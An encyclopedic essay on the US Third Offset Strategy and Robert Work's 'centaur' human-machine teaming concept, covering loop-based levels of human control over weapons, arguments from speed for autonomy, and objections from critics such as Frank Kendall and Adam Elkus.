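# The Third Offset Strategy and the centaur model: human-machine teaming versus full autonomy in US defense planning

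## Offset strategies, levels of human control and the arguments from speed

The Third Offset Strategy was an effort by the US Department of Defense, roughly from 2014 to 2017, to restore the American advantage over Russia and China in conventional war, chiefly through artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines. Its main advocate was Robert Work, Deputy Secretary of Defense from May 2014 to July 2017. Work wanted people and machines to fight as teams in which only people would decide to use lethal force, except against attacks too fast for people to handle. Journalists and think tanks called such a team a centaur, a term from a form of chess in which a person plays with a computer's help. The person in a centaur keeps the main decisions, at least in principle. How far that has held in American weapons and command systems depends on which decisions count as the main ones and on the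 reasons people have given for handing them to machines.

### What an offset strategy is

An offset strategy is a way to deter a larger opponent without matching its numbers. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, described it as a refusal to compete tank for tank or ship for ship. The United States instead combines better technology, which is not enough on its own, with new ways of organizing and fighting that reduce the value of the opponent's strengths. The purpose is to convince the opponent that an attack would fail, which deterrence theorists call deterrence by denial.

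In the early 1950s the United States needed to offset the strength of the Soviet army in central Europe. Work and Palomeros (2015) write in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* that President Eisenhower estimated NATO would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. Europe was still rebuilding and Washington wanted to balance its budget, so neither would pay for that many. Eisenhower's New Look policy cut manpower and relied on nuclear weapons, including small ones for use on the battlefield. Engineers eventually shrank a warhead to the size of a football for the Davy Crockett, a weapon meant for battalion commanders. The Army also reorganized its divisions to fight on a nuclear battlefield. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) recount in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* that it had abandoned this design by the early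 1960s, partly because the design depended on technology that no one had yet fielded. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had a comparable nuclear arsenal, and an American threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons was no longer believable.

The second offset began with a 1973 Pentagon research program that looked for another way to stop a Soviet attack and settled on conventional weapons that almost never missed. From 1977, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, built a strategy on these weapons. Soviet planners intended to attack in successive waves and could accept losing the first if a later one broke through, so the Americans needed to hit the rear waves before they reached the front. A project named Assault Breaker linked airborne sensors to ground-launched missiles that scattered anti-tank submunitions. (Robert Work dated its big demonstration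 to 1982 in one speech and 1977 in another; 1982 fits the rest of his account better.) Work said that by 1984 the Soviet General Staff had concluded that such weapons could be as destructive as tactical nuclear ones. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used an early battle network of linked sensors, command posts and weapons to defeat Iraqi armored formations built on the Soviet model.

This history looks neat partly because it was told in hindsight. Nobody in Eisenhower's administration spoke of a "first offset", and no Soviet invasion ever tested either strategy. Iraq's army was far weaker than the Soviet army the weapons were meant for. Gentile and colleagues, writing for the RAND Corporation, treat the story of the two offsets mainly as a tool that Work and his allies used to push the Pentagon to change, and consider its accuracy irrelevant. Its accuracy matters a little, though,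 because the case for a third offset assumed that the first two had worked.

The Pentagon sought a third offset strategy because the guided weapons behind the second had spread to its rivals. Andrew Marshall, its director of net assessment, had predicted in 1993 that rivals would one day match these weapons. By 2015, Work said, Russia and China were both spending money to reach rough parity, and Iran and Hezbollah could soon obtain similar weapons. This was a particular problem for the United States because it fights its wars overseas. Its forces would have to cross an ocean under accurate long-range missile fire, then fight an equally well-armed opponent, with jamming and cyberattacks throughout. The Pentagon calls this problem anti-access/area denial. Martinage (2014), in *Toward a New Offset Strategy*, had already proposed answering it with uncrewed systems and automation, along with stealthy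 long-range aircraft and undersea warfare. Work settled on AI and autonomy, which he divided into five building blocks. He did not expect a lasting lead this time, because commercial firms were developing the technology and anyone could buy it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officers call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. Suppose a ship's radar picks up an object closing at high speed (detect). Software compares its course, speed and radio signals with a set of known types and labels it a hostile missile (identify). A person or a machine then commits to shooting it down (decide). A launcher releases an interceptor, which steers itself to the target (fire). The crew or the software checks whether the object is gone (assess), and if it is still coming, the sequence starts again.

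With a human in the loop, the machine detects and identifies targets but launches nothing until an operator approves. If the operator hesitates or has left the console, the ship holds its fire by default.

With a human on the loop, the machine instead runs through all five steps without waiting for approval. An operator watches and can halt it, so doing nothing has the same effect as agreeing.

With a human out of the loop, the machine runs through the same steps and nobody can intervene before it fires. People make their decisions earlier, when they write the rules about what the system may shoot and when they switch it on in a particular place. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, presented these distinctions to diplomats in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015).

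Speed weakens the operator's veto. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, note that a supervisor of a fast defensive system may be unable to prevent the first mistaken shot and can only stop later ones. Requiring human approval before each shot has a different weakness, which their air combat example illustrates. A pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range cannot see it, so the pilot decides whether to fire based on altitude, speed and identification signals, mostly as reported by a computer.

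So the loop terms describe where human approval occurs, but not how good it is. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the loop concept suited simple, linear systems and is no longer useful. That seems right for a command network in which many programs feed data to one another and there is no clear moment of decision. For one weapon and one target, the terms still mark a real difference. However, they are descriptions rather than rules. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials often cite a Pentagon requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist.

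### Autonomy by function

Calling a weapon "autonomous" is not very informative unless one specifies which function it performs alone. As Scharre and Horowitz observe, a toaster and a land mine are both simple devices that work without supervision once set. The important difference between them is the task. A weapon's sophistication also does not determine how much control humans have over it. A mine is about as unintelligent as a weapon can be and has no human in the loop, while a very capable targeting program may do nothing until a person approves its suggestion.

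An engagement includes finding and tracking targets, ranking them, choosing which to attack, timing the shot and steering toward the target. Militaries automated several of these functions long ago. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 meters, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered itself toward the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew could not control it after launch, but they had fired it at a particular ship they had found, and it could not travel far enough to find a different one.

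In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz identified the Israeli Harpy as apparently the only loitering weapon of its kind then in service. Its operators launch it into an area, where it flies a search pattern until it detects an enemy radar and dives into it. They know what class of target it will attack, but not which specific target. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Work distinguished semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by when the target is chosen. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target, or a specific group of targets, before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its own target after a person activates it. The Pentagon's written definitions make roughly the same distinction.

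Some weapons are hard to place on the scale of human control. Crews fired the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s at a particular ship, using an estimated bearing and range. If the missile found nothing on arrival, it searched the whole area the ship could have reached since launch. The wider that search, the closer the crew came to choosing an area of sea rather than a particular ship. Robert Work counts the missile as autonomous.

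Militaries can also delegate tasks outside the engagement to machines. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) sorts military autonomy into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and monitoring of the system's own health. An uncrewed aircraft could do nearly all of this by itself while a person still decides on every target. Demonstrations of autonomous flight are therefore very weak evidence of who decides to shoot.

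### Four arguments from speed

People who want to give machines more authority usually say that war has become too fast for human decisions. This argument covers at least four separate claims. In his talk to the diplomats, Scharre listed three reasons why a military might take the human out of the loop: speed, lost communications and fear of what others will build. He counted the volume of an attack as part of speed, but it is better to separate them, because adding staff can help with volume even when it can't make up for a lack of time.

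The reaction-time argument is that the threat arrives before a person can respond. A missile that travels a kilometer a second and is first detected by radar 30 kilometers away leaves half a minute for the whole response. The evidence for this argument is good. By 2015, at least 30 countries used or were developing defensive systems for this reason that can fire on their own while a person watches. Robert Work believed people should decide on lethal force, but he made an exception for attacks "at machine speeds" on the same grounds, because he wanted a machine that could protect people from them. His example was Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where each incoming rocket will land and ignores those headed for empty ground.

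If the argument from speed is correct, it supports a narrow exception. A machine may fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft to defend an occupied place or vehicle, supervised by someone who can physically shut it off. Scharre and Horowitz found that militaries had kept such systems to about those limits. The argument lends little support to a weapon that searches for targets, since an attacker generally chooses when to strike and has time to ask for human approval. The limits are less clear in cyber defense, to which Work extended the same reasoning, because a program that fights back against an intruder may not stay within the network it protects.

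The volume argument is that there are more decisions than people to make them, even when no single decision is especially urgent. Work's clearest case for it, published by CNAS in 2021, uses the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 small submunitions over a group of armored vehicles. Each submunition finds and strikes a vehicle by itself within seconds, so keeping a human in the loop for every strike would take 40 operators, each watching one submunition. Because the strikes happen so quickly, the example involves speed as well as volume. Work argued that it is enough for a person to have chosen the group of vehicles.

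Having a person choose the set of targets is probably enough human control when the set is a column of tanks in an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. The argument from speed justifies letting software sort and rank targets, and delegating decisions within a set that a person has looked at. It does not establish how large that set can grow before the person's choice means little. Commanders can also hire more analysts or attack fewer targets per day, which a ship's crew under missile attack cannot do. The pressure now falls mostly on targeting staffs. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that concern from a hearing in Washington in September 2026. The risk is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. A person can formally remain in the loop while approving targets faster than anyone could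 examine them.

According to the lost-link argument, an uncrewed weapon must be able to act alone because an enemy will jam or cut its connection to its operator. Jamming is real, and Work described Ukrainian drones dropping out of the sky when Russian forces jammed their GPS signals. But his example concerns navigation. It supports building drones that can find their way without satellites, but does not by itself justify letting them pick targets.

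Scharre's talk narrows the claim. A drone with no link can still carry out surveillance or strike fixed targets that a person approved before takeoff, as cruise missiles do. Even with a connection only as fast as a 1990s dial-up modem, a person can authorize strikes on targets that turn up during the mission. The argument supports handing over target selection only when there is no link and the military still wants to hunt moving targets or wants the drone to defend itself, and then only for the length of the outage and within a bounded area. Commanders may still decline. The Pentagon developed a small loitering weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, to search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It worked in tests, but leaders judged the risk of hitting the wrong thing too high. A data link would have solved the problem but added cost and new vulnerabilities, and the weapon never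 entered service.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects to both the volume and the lost-link arguments. It accepts that autonomy is valuable when data are overwhelming or communications fail, but argues that these are also the conditions in which current AI models are most dangerously fragile and operators are most prone to automation bias. Showing that delegation is necessary therefore does not show that the machine will perform well.

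The rival argument is that a side that delegates more to machines will act first, so its opponent must delegate more too. Sadler (2016), a US Navy captain, makes a version of this argument in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*. He wrote that American forces must stay inside the enemy's "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. (This is a different loop from the one in "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".) Doing so requires machines that engage targets ever faster, which, he conceded, "diminishes direct human control".

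This argument has no obvious stopping point. A defender can use an incoming missile's speed to work out how much time is left for a human decision, but a rival's decision cycle has no fixed length. If one side takes ten seconds, the other wants to take nine, and human review is gone long before either reaches the limits of its computers. The reasoning also applies to attack as well as defense, and a side can act on it merely because it fears that its rival might delegate decisions to machines, without evidence that the rival has done so. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre said this could lead, perhaps after several decades, to a "battlefield singularity", a term from Chinese scholars for the point at which war moves too fast for human control.

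The usual reply to the argument from speed is that acting first helps only if the action is right. In May 2010 trading programs reacted to one another and the US stock market lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes, too quickly for people to step in. Scharre warned the diplomats of a similar "flash war" between weapons whose makers will not share their code. Both sides would have reason to avoid such a war, but neither could be sure of avoiding it by slowing down unless the other did too.

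Work himself accepted much of the rival argument's premise. He expected authoritarian governments, which distrust their own people, to drift toward full automation. He called this a hypothesis and offered thin evidence for it, citing a Russian general's forecast of a fully robotic unit that could fight independently and the way Soviet planners had once conceived their own strike networks. But he bet that people working with machines would beat machines working alone, so a rival that automated everything would be making a mistake, and the United States had no need to copy it.

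## The Third Offset, 2014 to 2017: what Robert Work proposed and what his critics answered

### How the strategy began

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the effort, which he called the Defense Innovation Initiative, on 15 November 2014, in a speech at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California and a memorandum to senior Pentagon officials. AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014) reprinted the memorandum's six points, only one of which concerns new technology. The rest are about training leaders, running wargames, developing new ways to fight, involving more of the department and improving its business practices. In the speech, Hagel listed robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing as fields to pursue, but his list did not include artificial intelligence.

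The technology point called for a new Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, named after the 1973 program behind the second offset. Hagel (2014), in *A New Era for the Defense Department*, promised to invite experts from inside and outside government to start with "a clean sheet of paper" and work out what the Pentagon should develop over the next three to five years and beyond. Money was short, and Hagel estimated that the automatic budget cuts called sequestration could take almost $1 trillion from the department over ten years.

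The idea was mainly Work's. FitzGerald and Brimley (2014), in *The New DOD Offset Strategy*, traced it to his confirmation as deputy secretary, and CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014) described it as his brainchild. President Obama announced Hagel's resignation nine days after the speech, but the next secretary, Ashton Carter, continued the effort. Work preferred to share the credit. When Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, called it "Bob Work's Third Offset Strategy" at the 2015 forum, Work answered that if people remembered it that way it would be a failure. In an early 2015 speech printed in Small Wars Journal, he said that the plural "offset strategies" was perhaps more accurate.

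Three internal reviews shaped the plan. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which Carter had set up earlier, looked for new uses for weapons the military already had. A set of portfolio reviews covered investments for the following years, and the long-range research program looked 20 or 30 years ahead. In the Department of Defense's November 2015 *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript, Work says the three agreed 70 to 75 percent of the time, which gave him a lot of confidence. Their agreement is probably weaker evidence than he thought, since all three groups worked for the same department on the same problem.

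Much of the push toward AI came from the Defense Science Board, a committee of experts that advises the Pentagon. Kendall, as under secretary for acquisition, commissioned its study of autonomy in November 2014. Work recalled in a public interview, transcribed in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), that the board told him AI and autonomy were the one competition the United States had to dominate. The board finished gathering information in August 2015, but the Pentagon did not release the report until a year later, so Work spent about nine months citing conclusions that outsiders could not read.

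The Defense Science Board (2016) concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, while admitting that this was hard to quantify. Work had likewise said that the study's members all believed this but could not prove it. The board distinguished autonomy from automation. An automated system, such as a land mine, follows fixed rules without deviating, while an autonomous system puts together its own possible courses of action and chooses between them.

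The board saw trust as the main obstacle. People have to know when a machine is working outside the conditions it was designed for, which the machine itself may not detect. They also have to know when its goal differs from theirs. The board wrote that in many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew and the flight computer were working toward different goals. The crew might be trying to stay on the approach path, for example, while the computer was trying to abort the landing. In war, an enemy may also try to fool the machine, a problem warehouse robots seldom face. The board therefore wanted machines that show what they are doing, behave predictably, let people interrupt them and keep a record of their reasoning.

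It also urged the Pentagon to move quickly, because rivals could buy much of the same commercial technology. This is hard to reconcile with the advice about trust, because it takes time to test a machine until commanders are right to rely on it, and a machine that keeps learning may need retesting.

The board recommended ten demonstration projects, including a $50 million effort to automate the response to cyberattacks. It also imagined networks of smart mines and undersea drones that could blockade a stretch of sea while distinguishing fishing boats from warships. Zenko noted in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems* that the board made no specific recommendation on fully autonomous lethal weapons for attack. The board listed several questions it had struggled with, including how the United States could compensate for adversaries with "very different rules of engagement" for such weapons.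 According to FAS's *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, the board did not examine catastrophic failures in any depth.

### The five building blocks

Work first listed his five building blocks in public at the November 2015 forum and explained them in more detail at CNAS on 14 December. All five were ways of putting AI and autonomy into a battle network. At Brookings, he used Britain's air defenses in the Second World War as an example of such a network. Radar stations and spotters with binoculars found the bombers, underground command centers decided how to respond, and fighters, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons dealt with the attack. Work wanted AI in every part of the network.

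The first block, learning machines, covered two different jobs, one of which was to help analysts. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had a program called Coherence Out of Chaos that sifted satellite data and pointed people to what deserved a closer look. Work's AI advisers thought similar software could warn of covert operations like those of the "little green men", the unmarked Russian soldiers who had appeared in Ukraine. Work later told an audience about a Silicon Valley company whose program had pieced together the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 from public posts. Pellerin (2016, *Work*) reported that the program had found a picture of a Russian missile launcher with a serial number and another of the same launcher leaving the area with one missile gone.

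Other learning machines would act on their own. When the crew of an EA-18 jamming aircraft met an unfamiliar radar signal, they had to fly home and hand it to specialists, who would produce a countermeasure later. ARC and BLADE, two programs at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to let software work out a response during the same flight. The strategy was about human-machine teams, but one block of it already included machines that would react without waiting for a person.

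Human-machine collaboration means using a machine to help a person "make better decisions faster". Work's favorite illustration was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat grandmasters and chess machines, though it is debatable how much a board game can show about war. His military example was the F-35 fighter, which combines data from its sensors and displays the result inside the pilot's helmet. Critics complained that the plane could not out-turn the older F-16. Work replied that it would win anyway, because its pilot would make better decisions. He also praised the software company Palantir for building tools that present data to a person instead of automating the decision. He thought such tools could help people make sense of the 90,000 posts that Islamic State put online each day.

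Assisted human operations meant giving soldiers wearable electronics, combat apps, heads-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons. Work compared this to the warning a car gives when it drifts out of its lane. He distinguished it from "enhanced" operations, which would change the body. He said at Brookings that rivals might genetically modify soldiers to go 48 hours without sleep, but that the United States was not pursuing this.

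Human-machine combat teaming puts crewed and uncrewed vehicles on the same mission. The Army had designed its Apache helicopter to operate with the Gray Eagle drone, and the Navy had designed its P-8 patrol aircraft to operate with the Triton drone. Work wanted to go further and have large undersea drones release medium-sized ones, which would release smaller ones. A single mission commander would direct a whole swarm, instead of several operators controlling each drone. On land, he said, "shame on us" if a robot was not first through the breach in ten years' time.

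The last block was what Work introduced in December 2015 as "network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons" that could keep working under jamming and cyberattack. The Pentagon was modifying the Small Diameter Bomb, for instance, to navigate without GPS. Work compared this to the Cold War, when every major system had to withstand the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion.

A learning network would tie the five blocks together. Work described seven missiles flying at a group of enemy ships. One climbs above the rest to record how the ships defend themselves, detects something not in its library and reports it. A learning machine suggests a response, a human commander adjusts the plan and the next seven missiles fly with changed software. In this example, the commander makes decisions only between salvos. Work admitted that many people in the Pentagon doubted anyone could perfect such a network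 or protect it from attack.

Work did not ask for much money by Pentagon standards. For the 2017 budget, he told the CNAS audience to expect something like $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations. By January 2017, he put the cost of new demonstrations and capability development at about $25 billion over fiscal years 2016 to 2018 (Eliason 2017, *An Interview with Robert O. Work*), a little over 1 percent of a defense budget of about $600 billion a year. He and Carter had deliberately not budgeted for what would follow the demonstrations so that the next administration could choose which to continue, but this also made the strategy easy to drop.

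### What people would still decide

In December 2015 Work stated his limit on lethal machines and, almost immediately, his exception for attacks at machine speed. A month earlier he had listed such attacks: cyberattacks, jamming, strikes on satellites, and missiles arriving at Mach 6.

He described the exception somewhat differently each time. In March 2016, as Pellerin reported, he told a Washington Post forum that the Pentagon would not give a machine lethal authority and would delegate decisions only for things that go "faster than human reaction time". His examples were cyber and electronic warfare, which do not usually kill people directly. That December he added missile defense back in. He told Brookings that the Navy's Aegis system had had an automatic setting since 1986 because sailors can't plot 60 missiles by hand coming in at two or three times the speed of sound. He said a human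 would make any *offensive* decision to kill.

Machines could therefore act alone when the action was defensive and too fast for people. That rule is fairly clear, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported Work assuring an Air Force audience in 2016 that the technology was meant to strengthen and speed up human control. However, the rule leaves open what counts as a human decision in an attack, and Work's language about weapons made this less clear. A few minutes after speaking of "semi-autonomous" weapons at CNAS, he summed up the same block as "autonomous weapons". He had also said "autonomous weapons" in November, and he said it again at Brookings a year later, so it may not have been a slip. The distinction matters because only an autonomous weapon selects its own targets.

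Work's examples show what he meant better than his labels do. At Brookings he described American pilots setting out to find the Japanese fleet near Saipan in 1944. Their commander told them to attack a carrier if they saw one, and otherwise a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, then a destroyer, and so on down to support ships. "That's exactly what we'll tell autonomous machines," Work said. A human would be in control because a human would set the targets and priorities.

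This is much looser control than approving each attack. The commander has chosen types of ship and an order of preference, and the machine finds and picks the individual ship. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy would pass the same test. The comparison with the pilots also slightly overstates the machine's abilities, because a pilot with a list of ship types can still notice something the list doesn't cover, such as a ship trying to surrender.

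Work relayed a similar idea for air combat after the November 2015 forum. Paul Kaminski, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, had told him that an uncrewed fighter was a long way off, but that a pilot might control four uncrewed wingmen by turning knobs to give each a task. One task was to scan a sector and fire at anything that did not send back a friendly identification signal. The pilot would decide before any target had appeared, and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could look the same as an enemy.

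So when Work said that a human would make every offensive decision, he seems to have meant that a human would order the attack and set its terms. In the interview with Eliason, he said he did not think the United States would ever build a completely autonomous robot that used lethal force, but thought it might build one that did so "at the behest of the human". How much this limits the machine depends on how specific the order is. A machine ordered to attack warships anywhere in the Philippine Sea would have far more to decide than one ordered to sink a particular carrier.

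A reporter at Brookings raised a different worry. He pointed out that people follow their GPS into lakes, so a commander could come to trust a computer that was systematically wrong. Work answered that the services would have to choose commanders who considered the machine's advice and then used their own experience. He added that if commanders were just going to follow that advice, the military might as well "go automatic". His answer offers a good test of whether a human and a machine are really working as a team, but it is a weak remedy for automation bias, since even an experienced officer may have no independent way to check what the screen shows.

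### Who called it a centaur

Work called the idea human-machine collaboration and combat teaming. He told the chess story at the November 2015 forum but did not use the word "centaur" in his answers there, and he did not use it at Brookings a year later. He may have used it elsewhere, but other people popularized the label.

Within days of the forum, writers were using "centaur" for what Work had called "human-machine teaming". Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, a note that CNAS sent to the press the following Monday, said that human-machine teaming was "also called" centaur warfighting. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* used the word in its headline but attributed it to the chess world and noted that Work had said "human-machine teaming". It also quoted Tom Greco, an Army intelligence official, who said that experts at an Army conference had discussed centaur chess as a way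 for a helicopter pilot to manage several drones. Adam Elkus, a doctoral student in computational social science, was less careful about the word's source. In War on the Rocks' *Man, the Machine, and War*, he wrote that Work had announced a "centaur" approach and explained what Work had meant by the word.

In centaur chess, the person makes the final decision on every move. Work did not promise that much human control, and Breaking Defense noted in its original article that the model "doesn't always apply", with missile defense and cybersecurity as the exceptions.

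### Why Work expected teams to win

Work had a moral reason for keeping people in charge, but he also argued that it would help win wars. That argument depends on his bet that human-machine teams would beat machines alone, his hypothesis that authoritarian states would automate fully, and a third claim, that democracies have better people for this kind of fighting. If all three are true, the United States can keep its limits on autonomy and still have a military advantage.

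He supported the claim about people mostly with history and anecdote. Between the world wars, every major power had access to tanks, aircraft and radios, and the advantage went to those who combined them best. France had more and better-armored tanks than Germany in 1940 but did not put radios in them. The US Navy's carrier officers experimented constantly between the wars and won at Midway six months after the United States entered the war. Its submariners had not experimented as much, and they took two years to fix their problems. He also liked to tell a story about bored sailors on the first long patrols of American missile submarines, who built a device that measured the electrical resistance of candies to find the ones with peanut butter.

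The stories show that initiative is useful, but not that democracies have more of it. Work cited the German army of 1940 as a model of officers thinking for themselves, yet it was fighting for a dictatorship. He was also cautious about the future. When asked in December 2015 whether the United States had any lasting advantage, he said only that it had a marked one at the start.

Work's evidence about authoritarian states was mainly the Soviet plan for automatic strike networks. He said American networks had developed around chat rooms, where a pilot back from a mission could tell others what had gone wrong and what to try next, while authoritarian governments saw such people as "potential sand in the gears". If competition forced those governments to give junior officers more freedom, he would welcome that too, because it would make their armed forces more democratic. This part of the argument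 is hard to test because Work would have counted either outcome as a success. It also leaves out the possibility that a rival could give its officers freedom in battle while denying freedom to its citizens.

Work's argument depends mostly on the claim that human-machine teams beat machines alone. Besides citing chess, he argued that automated systems run on algorithms built from old data, while a thinking enemy keeps changing what it does. This was a reasonable view of the software of 2015, but it could become outdated as the technology changes.

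The claims are also in some tension with each other. If Work was right that rivals would automate, their attacks would come faster, and more of the war would happen too quickly for humans to react, which is where he allowed machines to act alone. A rival could therefore increase the number of situations in which American machines acted alone just by speeding up its attacks. Work's distinction between defense and offense would slow this only if the two stayed easy to tell apart.

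### Objections from two sides

Elkus doubted that the teams would be easy to build. He pointed out that the idea was old. In 1960 the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider had proposed a "man–computer symbiosis" in which people would set goals and judge results while machines did the routine work. One of Licklider's examples was planning a battle. Elkus agreed with Work that full automation was out of the question, because replacing people to make a job easier often creates new problems. But he worried that teams have problems of their own. People have limited attention, the software of the time was narrow and brittle, and both weaknesses show up at the interface between them. To work with a human staff, a machine would also need some representation of military doctrine and practice, much of which exists as habit and experience. If engineers failed at this, the "human" part of the human-machine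 team could get lost.

He also expected trouble from Pentagon bureaucracy and from public opposition to machines making decisions in war. Scharre, who largely supported Work, agreed about the bureaucracy. He told Breaking Defense that people were America's main advantage, but that its institutions held it back the most. Elkus's practical objections were probably the most useful criticism of the strategy at the time, because they showed its supporters what they would have to get right.

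Kendall, by contrast, accepted that human-machine teams might work but worried that they would lose to machines without human supervision. He had ordered the autonomy study, and in a cover memo quoted by Inside Defense, he warned that adversaries were developing autonomous systems "at a rapid rate". In August 2016, the month the study was released, he spoke to an Army conference in Williamsburg, Virginia. Breaking Defense reported his remarks and the Army's response in *Should US Unleash War Robots?*

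Kendall described an Israeli experiment with a tank that automatically detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back," he said, and others would do it. American forces took care not to kill civilians, which slowed their decisions. An enemy who cared less could act sooner, and this might put American forces at "a fundamental disadvantage". Work believed that humans with machines would make better decisions than machines alone. Kendall said Work might be right, but he did not know for how long, because computers kept improving.

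Kendall's tank example shows, perhaps more than he intended, how broadly the word "defensive" can be interpreted. Returning fire is defensive and has to be quick, so it seems to fit Work's exception. But a missile defense system destroys a missile, while the tank would kill whoever had fired at it, and perhaps people nearby. Kendall also asked whether it is "meaningful human control" if a missile searches a few hundred square meters for armored vehicles and attacks what it finds. He took meaningful human control to be the Pentagon's policy, but the written policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

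Kendall was not proposing unrestricted autonomy. He gave one of the best arguments against it, an example borrowed from DARPA's director in which an advanced image-recognition program labeled a baby with a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat. A Pentagon spokesman later wrote to the reporter to stress that Kendall had not suggested changing any policy.

Three Army leaders answered him the same day. Patrick Murphy, the Army's under secretary, said that American soldiers protect people and that the country would not compromise on this even if its enemies did. General Dennis Via added that the rules of war still applied. These are good reasons for the United States to accept a disadvantage, but they do not show that there wouldn't be one.

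General David Perkins, who ran the Army's training and doctrine command, said that an artillery shell is already autonomous once it has left the gun, because nobody can stop it if a school bus drives into its path. The Army handles this by studying beforehand where civilians are likely to be and how far its weapons are likely to miss, and then writing rules of engagement. Perkins said it could do the same for weapons with ten times more autonomy. He was right that people can exercise judgment before a weapon is launched. But a shell goes where a soldier aimed it, while a weapon that chooses its own target could misidentify the bus as a tank and turn toward it. Planning for such a weapon means predicting its software's errors as well as where it might land.

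The article connected the dispute to what General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the "Terminator conundrum". Selva asked when humans would want to cross the line of letting machines decide to kill, and "who wants to cross it first". The second question is harder for Work's strategy because a country that waits runs the risk Kendall described, but going first gives every other country a reason to follow.

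Work never fully answered Kendall, but he made some concessions. At Brookings in December 2016 he said that the United States would have many more restrictions than its authoritarian competitors and that this was "something that we have to watch". A month later he told Eliason that humans would always make the decisions about offensive lethal action, but added that people would need to check again in 30 years. He was now treating the limit less as a principle than as a judgment about the technology and the competition, which a later government could revise.

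Work told Eliason that the Soviets had wanted to press the "I believe button" and let the machine decide, and that the United States was not seeking this. Yet at Brookings he had used the same phrase for American sailors switching Aegis to automatic. The difference, in his account, was that the sailors did so only in a narrowly defined defense.

### What happened to the name, and to Work's views

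Work joked at Brookings that he and his interviewer were the only people who liked the name "Third Offset," but said he was fairly optimistic that the effort would continue whatever anyone called it. He left office in July 2017, a few months after founding Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video. The name then largely dropped out of Pentagon language, though much of the research continued under other names.

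By April 2020, Work was vice chair of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to advise on the subject, and he thought the Pentagon had still not fully committed itself. In CNAS's *Transcript from Military AI Applications* (2020), he said that guided weapons had been easy to sell because any soldier could see the use of a bomb that hit its target, but nobody had found an equally simple way to explain AI. He put the coming year's spending on AI research and autonomy together at about $2.5 billion, out of a $740 billion budget, and wanted at least ten times as much. China was writing about "intelligentized" combat, he said, and the Pentagon had to "run like you're losing", as the old advice to politicians goes.

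Trust was also still a problem. Work recalled that during the 1973 Yom Kippur War the United States rushed anti-tank missiles to Israel, but Israeli soldiers were reluctant to use them because they had never trained with them. He expected even stronger reluctance to use AI. More encouragingly, the Army had recently breached a complex obstacle of ditches, wire and mines in an experiment using only robots. The robots were clumsy, but the experiment was roughly what Work had asked for in 2015.

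By then he also described the human role more precisely than he had in office. He told the CNAS audience that the Pentagon would not let a machine make a life-or-death decision by itself. A human would decide "what target or type of target or group of target to attack", and the machine might do everything after that. If it made a mistake, the commander who used it would be accountable, because a machine is not a moral agent. This rule generalized the Saipan example, and it is both clearer and considerably more permissive than "humans decide on lethal force".

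Work went further in a later book chapter. He wrote in *An extract from the chapter AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy* that the people who devised the strategy had never expected machines to be perfect, and that a machine only had to decide faster than a person and no worse. In 2015 he had argued that a person and a machine together would decide better than a machine alone. The chapter's standard does not require a person to add anything, and there would be a strong case for letting a machine that met it act by itself.

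The chapter also treats human-machine teams as a stage on the way to "robotic warfare", a new military revolution in which the United States should try to be first. Work gave three reasons why the military would come to depend more on uncrewed systems: each active-duty service member cost well over $100,000 a year, future battles would be extremely deadly, and the machines would get better. Machine-only teams would become common alongside the mixed ones, and at some point this would turn into robotic warfare. Work presented this as what the strategy's designers had believed all along. His speeches contain hints of it, such as the robot going first through the breach, but in office he had spoken far more about making people more effective.

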